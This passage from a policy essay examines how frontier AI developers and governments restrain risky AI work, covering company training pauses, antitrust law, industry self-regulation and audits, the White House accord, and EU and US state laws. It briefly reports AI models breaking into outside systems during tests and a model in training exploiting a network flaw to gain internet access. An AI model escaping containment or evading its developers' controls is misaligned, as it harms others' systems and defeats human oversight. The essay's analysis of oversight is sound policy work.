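|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: the model Mythos | Tests of its ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| August | OpenAI: some work on its model Astra, two weeks of one kind of training, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Another OpenAI model's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Astra's results in cyber tests |
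| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training got past network controls on 20 September |
| November to January | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also reported pauses in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI said its tighter measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. Its September pause is harder to separate from an accident. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI urgently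 halted the work after a model used a flaw in the network's address system to gain limited internet access.

These pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices for the sake of others, because repairing its own containment is in a company's interest anyway. But the pauses were unilateral. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until their training runs met the company's requirements. She did not make the restart depend on what competitors did.

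OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The effect of its new monitoring is easier to measure. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the affected training runs need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The pause lasted 11 days, but the extra computing power is needed for as long as the monitoring continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had also held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing other products. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes as built to find and exploit security flaws.

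Anthropic's latest delay looks more like restraint for its own sake. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and backed independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 30 November Amodei announced the six-week delay in a second essay. He said the delay would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

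Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR has estimated that Anthropic now improves its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress would equal losing about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. The actual loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has.

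If leading companies are usually within a few months of each other, as his remark suggests, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close, so the strictest promise to delay in version 3.0 will seldom apply. The November delay therefore seems to go beyond what the policy required. A company can weaken its written promise and still hold back more than it promised, but others can't rely on it to do so again.

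Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for a stock market listing, and had said the reason was to protect its weights from theft. Guarding a valuable asset is partly self-interest. Still, the author believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provided a check on a safety claim that no safety inspector could provide.

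Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious competitive damage. But one day's price is poor evidence, especially since index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, according to Tech Trenches.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Rivals who can't rely on each other's separate promises could sign a contract, but competition law may forbid it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors plainly agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A joint promise to release nothing for six months could look like such an agreement. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing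 that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that it is for Congress to decide whether competition is good for the public.

Common technical standards have a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge, because courts normally weigh their benefits against their harm to competition. A promise by every company to run the same cyber tests before a release, and to release whenever it passes, restricts competition much less than a fixed delay.

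European Union law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans restrictive agreements but exempts some that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, and restrict competition no more than necessary. In 1999 the European Commission accepted an agreement among makers of washing machines to stop producing the least energy-efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. An agreement among developers to meet a minimum safety standard resembles the washing-machine agreement, unless they also agree not to exceed the standard, which would make it more like the car makers' cartel.

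A developer can pause by itself without breaking these rules. Coordinating a pause with rivals is riskier, because exchanging release dates or training plans may itself be illegal. Even a public offer to slow down if others do could attract the attention of the US Federal Trade Commission, which has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition. The risk would be lower if an independent body collected the information and told the companies only whether each had met a common standard, though this would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

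Companies may, however, jointly ask a legislature to bind them all. In his November essay, Amodei called for a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. American developers would then not need a private agreement to slow down, and a company's decision to delay would not depend on guessing whether its rivals would do the same. Developers outside American jurisdiction could still continue.

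## Can an industry police itself if outsiders audit it?

Even without a law, developers can make a joint promise and hire outsiders to check that each of them keeps it. AI companies have barely begun to do this. American chemical manufacturers and nuclear plant operators have policed themselves for decades, with very different results.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of every chemical company. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

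The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much, and a programme to save office paper could count. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the grades. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but after about ten years it had expelled nobody for that. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

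King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care worked, using a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of certain toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a chemical with a one-pound limit for accidental spills counted 5,000 times as much as one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

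Large, well-known companies that depended heavily on chemicals were more likely to be members. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, as in Olson's "privileged" groups. But companies that polluted more than was normal for their size and products were also more likely to be members. Membership helped careless companies by making them look the same as careful ones.

Members of the programme then cleaned up more slowly than non-members, relative to the norm in their part of the industry. Members' total emissions fell no faster after 1990 than before, while those of other companies began to fall faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve more than members, by drawing campaigners' and officials' attention to them.

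They are more confident that membership didn't help than that it did harm. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

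### Expulsion and certification

A programme that never expels anyone attracts companies that will not follow its code, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose membership is worth 5 to any company, and following the code costs a clean company 3 and a dirty company 8. If nobody checks, both companies join, ignore the code and gain 5 each. Now suppose that a member that ignores the code has a 50 per cent chance of expulsion, which takes away the 5 and costs another 10 in bad publicity. A company that joins and ignores the code now loses 2.5 on average. The clean company therefore joins and complies, gaining 2, and the dirty company stays out.

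There is some evidence that real programmes work this way. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a comparison by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade association programmes, using data on over 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox presents this link as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

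Trade associations have few penalties besides expulsion. Fines can raise antitrust concerns, and so can a joint boycott of a company that refuses to take part. A member that dislikes its punishment can resign. Expulsion therefore deters a company only if membership is worth keeping, and it can't deter companies that never joined.

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain third-party certification. Two studies compared members' plants with those of non-members between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined the frequency and severity of accidents at 1,136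 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies allowed for the possibility that companies that chose to join already differed from the rest.

Certification may still have helped despite these results, because accidents are rare and a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But the results count against the hopeful account in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, where King cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". One likely reason for the disappointing results is that certifiers check whether a company has the required management system, and a plant can have good procedures and records but still have high emissions.

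### Nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, it sends a team to each plant. The teams include engineers from other operators, who watch the staff at work and can recognise shortcuts that an accountant would miss. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grade from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn how their colleagues' plants did. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost an operator money even if no accident follows.

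INPO also has a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Joseph Rees, who studied self-regulation in both industries, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered it to shut down.

American law also makes the operators share the cost of a serious accident. If the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible, every reactor operator has to contribute. Suppose there are five operators, and an accident at any one of them would cost each operator 100. An inspection that cuts one operator's chance of an accident from 3 to 1 per cent then saves the other four an expected total of 8, so they would gladly pay 5 for it. Inspection is needed partly because the cost is shared, which leaves a careless operator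 bearing only a fifth of the cost of its own accident.

Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The evidence is weaker than for the chemical industry in one respect, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so later improvements can't all be attributed to INPO.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
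|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | Each company assessed itself | Teams that included staff from other operators |
| Consequence of a bad result | Offers of help and gentle pressure | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums |
| Cost of another member's accident | Damage to the industry's reputation | The same, plus a share of the compensation |
| Role of the law | General environmental rules and the threat of more | A specialist regulator that could close a plant |

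Outside certification gave Responsible Care the independent check it had lacked, but did not measurably reduce emissions or accidents. This suggests that audits need to be combined with something else, such as the threat of expulsion, a requirement to pay for other members' accidents, or a regulator. But we can't tell from two industries which of these matters most. Nuclear power also had an advantage that AI lacks. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a company that shut a plant for repairs had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival.

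### The White House accord

Nash observed that trade associations took on policing their members' environmental practices only where the public and government thought an industry was unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Leading AI companies were in a similar position in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, it provides for an outside check on each company.

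The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which describes four layers of control.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How good the controls must be to count as "robust" |
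| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a launch |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they test and what they may see |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

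The accord isn't legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. The public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both keep the promise to hire an auditor yet get audits of very different quality. One might choose a firm that helped design the controls it is now checking, or might leave its largest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications for auditors, but the accord doesn't rule out either of her examples.

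The accord resembles Responsible Care in asking for procedures rather than results. A developer can have all four layers in place and still release a dangerous model, because the accord sets no limit on acceptable risk. It has no procedure for expelling a member and doesn't make the signatories pay for each other's accidents. Its suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" is at most a mild threat. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. King considers such a forum useful because programmes often need new rules as they grow, but he also lists impartial checks and pressure from government or campaigners among the features of effective programmes.

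King and Lenox's study would be very hard to repeat for the accord. They could compare members with non-members because the law made both report their emissions. There is no such public record of how often AI companies' controls fail, and the accord doesn't create one.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

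The order of these dates limits what the first round can achieve. A company may hire its auditor a month before a minimum standard exists. If the standard arrives at the end of January, the board committee will have little or no time to learn whether the company meets it. The auditor might use January to examine the company's existing controls, but the committee's first meeting will probably deal more with plans than with findings. The announced dates don't include a deadline for finishing the first audit.

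The government may still draw conclusions soon afterwards. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That deadline falls around 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

### How to audit a safety framework

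*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. By then, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. METR, one of the possible reviewers the paper discusses, employs at least one of the people who wrote it.

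A review starts with an agreement on its scope, such as which version of the framework it covers and for what period. The reviewer then turns the framework into a list of checkable controls. For xAI's rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test, the controls might be that xAI runs the test on every model before release, that someone other than the model's developers confirms the score, and that xAI doesn't deploy any model that scores above 50 per cent.

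Next, the reviewer gathers evidence. For the first control, it could compare the list of released models with the test records. For the second, it could ask who confirmed each score and interview some of those people separately. It then decides whether the company met each control, failed it, or left too little evidence to tell. The board and management receive the detailed findings, and the company decides how much to tell everyone else. Finally, the company fixes the problems, and a thorough arrangement would delay certain work until they were fixed.

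Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition.

| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and specialists in each subject |
| Evidence | Published documents and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also records of daily work, and technical systems |
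| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| Told to the public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company could choose the minimal version and truthfully announce that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance, even if that firm found serious breaches. The accord goes beyond the minimal version in one way, by requiring its auditor to assess whether controls actually work, which an auditor can't do from organisation charts.

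The suggestion to combine two kinds of firm comes from a shortage of suitable reviewers. Large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and keeping clients' secrets, but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, know frontier AI but have less of this experience. Together they could cover most of the work, though each might assume the other had checked something that neither had.

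A compliance review checks only whether a company did what it promised, not whether the promise was good enough, which Homewood and colleagues call adequacy. A company with a vague framework can easily pass, so audits give companies another reason to be vague. Homewood and colleagues recommend that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check. If reviewers published that list, companies would at least face some embarrassment for being vague.

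### Access to the company, and who pays

The breaches a reviewer can find depend on what the reviewer can access. Published policies show what a company says it will do. Internal reports show whether it has a procedure, and activity logs show whether anyone follows it. To confirm that a safeguard works, a reviewer may also need to examine the model or the systems around it.

Giving auditors more access raises the risk of leaks, the problem Coe and Vaynman described for states. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They propose ordinary safeguards, such as reading rooms, a log of every file the reviewer opens, and showing each reviewer only part of the material. Leaks between competitors are a particular danger if one audit firm works for several developers, as will probably happen when few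 firms have the skills.

Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, but employees may hold back. They may fear their managers or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Many also expect to make money if a successful launch raises the company's value. Anonymous surveys and private interviews help, as does a clear statement that confidentiality agreements don't stop staff from answering the reviewer.

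Under the accord, each company will hire its own auditor and would normally pay it too, which creates a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 1 a year from a client and hopes to keep it for ten years. A critical report has a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, so its expected cost is 5. If the auditor hides a breach by writing a favourable report instead, there is a 5 per cent chance that the breach will come out later. The auditor is then financially better off reporting the breach only if exposure would cost it more than 100, or a century of profit from that client.

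A large firm with thousands of clients could lose that much if its reputation were ruined, which is an argument for using one. A small firm that earns most of its income from one AI company couldn't lose as much, so its reputation gives it a weaker reason to be honest. Auditors may still refuse to sign a false report out of professional pride, whatever they stand to lose. Homewood and colleagues advise companies to choose a reviewer that doesn't also sell them consulting or model tests, since a reviewer with those contracts would lose more income if it lost the client. That rule could exclude some of the evaluation firms that know the models best.

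Payment matters less if the company can't punish a critical auditor. If the auditor had only a 5 per cent chance of losing its contract over a critical report, exposure would need to cost it just over 10 instead of 100. A fixed term of several years would help, as would letting the board committee rather than management appoint the auditor.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" could also cover outsiders who work inside the company all year. An auditor usually comes in afterward and reconstructs what happened from records. An embedded evaluator could watch a training run in progress, test a model before staff start using it, and attend the meeting where managers decide whether a result crosses a threshold.

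In the nuclear industry, INPO's teams make temporary visits, while the NRC keeps full-time resident inspectors at every plant who can go almost anywhere on site.

A permanent presence matters most for short breaches. Suppose a developer runs an unreleased model without the required safeguards for two months and then adds them. A reviewer who makes one unannounced visit a year and looks only at current practice has a 17 per cent chance of arriving during those two months. Good logs would let the reviewer find the lapse later, but by then the model might already have escaped or helped to build its successor. Rivals also need to hear of a breach quickly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and an annual report is slow when developers lead their rivals by only a few months.

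Embedded evaluators have weaknesses too. People who share an office with the staff may come to see things their way, a risk the NRC limits by reassigning its inspectors after some years. Embedded evaluators also learn far more than auditors do about unreleased products, so a leak would do more damage. And an evaluator who sees a breach achieves little if the contract only allows a confidential report to the managers responsible for it. To reassure competitors, the evaluator needs the right to tell someone outside the company, at least in general terms, that the company is no longer keeping its commitment.

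Evaluators and auditors can also do different jobs. The evaluator would be better at judging whether a model is dangerous, and the auditor would be better at checking whether the company consulted the evaluator and acted on the evaluator's findings.

### Can a broken promise be consumer deception?

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but an existing law might. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, welcomes the accord partly because the companies made their promises in public, which could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to punish a company that breaks them. The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A statement counts as deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions.

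The FTC has long applied this ban to companies that broke the promises in their own privacy policies. Mondaq's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach By States* (2025) counts at least 50 data privacy or cybersecurity cases that the FTC resolved between 2010 and 2020, though some may not have involved a broken promise. The ban could apply to AI safety promises in a similar way. If a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks its controls when no auditor exists, it has made a false statement that a hospital or bank might well have relied on when choosing an AI supplier.

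Most disputes would be less clear. A promise isn't a lie just because the company later fails to keep it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. Claims that use words such as "robust" are hard to prove false, whereas an investigator could quickly check a promise such as "we will hire an external auditor by 31 December". The company could also argue that ordinary chatbot users never read the accord and chose the product for other reasons.

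The penalty may also be too small. For a first deception, the FTC can generally order a company to stop but can't fine it, and heavy fines become possible only if the company then breaks the order. A developer that expects to gain a great deal from one early release may not be deterred by a later order to stop. Still, an FTC investigation could compel a company to hand over its internal documents, which no private auditor can do. An order can also require regular outside assessments for years, so audits that had been voluntary could become compulsory after one proven deception.

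Punishing companies for breaking promises would give them a reason to make fewer, and the penalties wouldn't apply to a developer that never signed the accord. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new frontier company refused to follow the standard. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the normal standard of care and hold companies that never signed to it, but the Institute expects this to take time.

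It also raises the opposite concern, that officials will punish companies too freely. The accord doesn't specify which agency decides whether controls are robust, or whether a company that passed its audit is safe from prosecution. An administration could use this uncertainty against a developer it disliked. Developers would then have reason to fear displeasing the government as much as an actual breach, so the threat of punishment would do little to encourage compliance.

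### Federal tests with unpublished rules

Separately from the accord, the US government offers to examine some models before their release. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for this, and on 4 August the White House presented it to a group of leading AI companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the system but that the administration doesn't plan to publish it.

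Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the talks. A developer may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible. Officials from several parts of the government review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees have only limited use of it. Limiting employees' use would address a gap in many other schemes, which let companies use a dangerous model internally before anyone has examined it.

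The system reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security. According to one of Nolan's sources, officials haven't clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to make that decision may be classified.

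Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the exact questions in a test for cyberattack skills could train a model to hide those skills, and criminals might learn from the questions too. But an examiner can publish what the test covers and the passing score without publishing the questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only the technology companies know what is in it.

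The secrecy also makes the system less effective against free-riding. A developer that submits its model and waits 30 days can't be sure that its rivals have to do the same, unless the government tells it. Customers can't tell whether a company skipped the review or had a model that didn't qualify for it. The FTC would struggle to show that a company had misled consumers by breaking terms they had never seen.

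Smaller developers have a different complaint. Officials discussed the terms with only a handful of companies, and open-weight models appear to be outside the system. The exemption spares their makers the wait before launch, but it also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry officials in Washington. A leader that delays a launch by a full 30 days loses about a quarter of its average lead over the best open-weight models. Makers of open-weight models still fear that the exemption will hurt them, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government seems to have approved.

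Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" created in secret. If he is right, the reviews may be less voluntary than they appear, since a developer might not dare to release a model that officials disliked. Representative Lori Trahan also objects to the secrecy, but she wants the oversight written into law. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would assign the oversight to a civilian-led federal body whose decisions the public could question.

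## Does law made at several levels of government close the gaps?

The European Union and three American states now have laws on frontier AI, and these also cover developers that never made a voluntary commitment. A developer that works across borders may have to comply with all four, and some of its work may still fall outside all of them.

Suppose a developer has its legal seat in one country and trains its models in another, and neither country has a law on frontier AI. The developer earns $2 billion a year. It trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. The table shows the main things each of these governments can demand from January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

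| Government | Documents | Incident reports | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (the European Commission's AI Office) | Notice within two weeks that a model has passed 10²⁵ operations; technical documentation on request; access to the model for testing | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | A published safety framework; a report on each new model by its release; regular summaries of the risks of internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
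| New York | A published safety framework; a report on each new model; registration with the state | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two countries that could most easily send an inspector to the company's headquarters or data centre have no right to any of these documents.

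For this company, 3 per cent of turnover is $60 million. If a breach has a one-in-four chance of discovery, a company that cared only about money would commit a first breach of the Illinois law whenever it stood to gain more than $250,000, or just over an hour's revenue. The European fine would deter breaches worth up to $15 million, or about three days' revenue. Losing a market is a bigger threat. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". If Europe brings in 15 per cent of the company's sales, a ban would cost it $300 million a year in sales.

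### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models may pose "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies above that threshold at 5 to 15 worldwide.

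The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with more specific measures. The Code appeared in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list.

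A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories mainly have to show that they follow the Code. Their easier supervision is the kind of incentive Olson described, available only to those who join. The arrangement isn't very strict, though, because a signatory may withdraw at any time and the AI Office promised patience with companies that needed time to put the measures in place.

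The Code doesn't generally require companies to publish in full what they submit. Mistral never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but if one of its models exceeds the threshold, the Code requires the company to give the AI Office one. The regulator may therefore have a framework that customers and rivals have never seen.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine these companies on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about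 security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data. Some of the recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models under test. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, so it sent them formal requests, and on 6 November it sent more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In such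 cases, a duty to report is of little use even if the company is honest.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies.

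Any case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who say this exempts internal tests. But the Act requires makers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that stem from development, and Bloomberg's sources say the break-ins could count as a failure to do so. The Commission's argument seems stronger for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the law regulates a model least when its safeguards may still be unfinished.

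The Commission has far stronger tools that it doesn't appear to have used yet. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can demand any access the developer's own staff have, including access to a model's weights. It can make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' work so that the company can't learn their tests. When it appoints outside experts, it considers whether they worked for any AI provider in the previous twelve months, which reduces conflicts of interest. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

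Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety and could help use these powers, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. If those 40 worked only on the companies above the threshold, there would be between three and eight officials for each company. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complains that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

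### Three state laws from one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow its definitions, thresholds and structure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

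In California, such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. A dispute like the one over xAI's threshold for lying could therefore end up in court. But a developer can still choose its own threshold or leave it vague. Its report on each new model must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the part outsiders played, according to Goodwin (2025).

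California defines a critical safety incident to include death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control over a model. It also includes catastrophic harm. A model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls qualifies only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report a similar event to California. When an event does qualify, California may receive the report twelve days after Illinois.

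Illinois requires the independent audit that the other two laws lack. Latham & Watkins report that a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance, and that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. According to LegiScan, the law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing results. These rules go further than the White House accord. However, the audit requirement starts only on 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months after the governor signed the law, and the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. California legislators took up the quality of auditors in AB 1405, a bill to create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

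### Protection for people who report breaches

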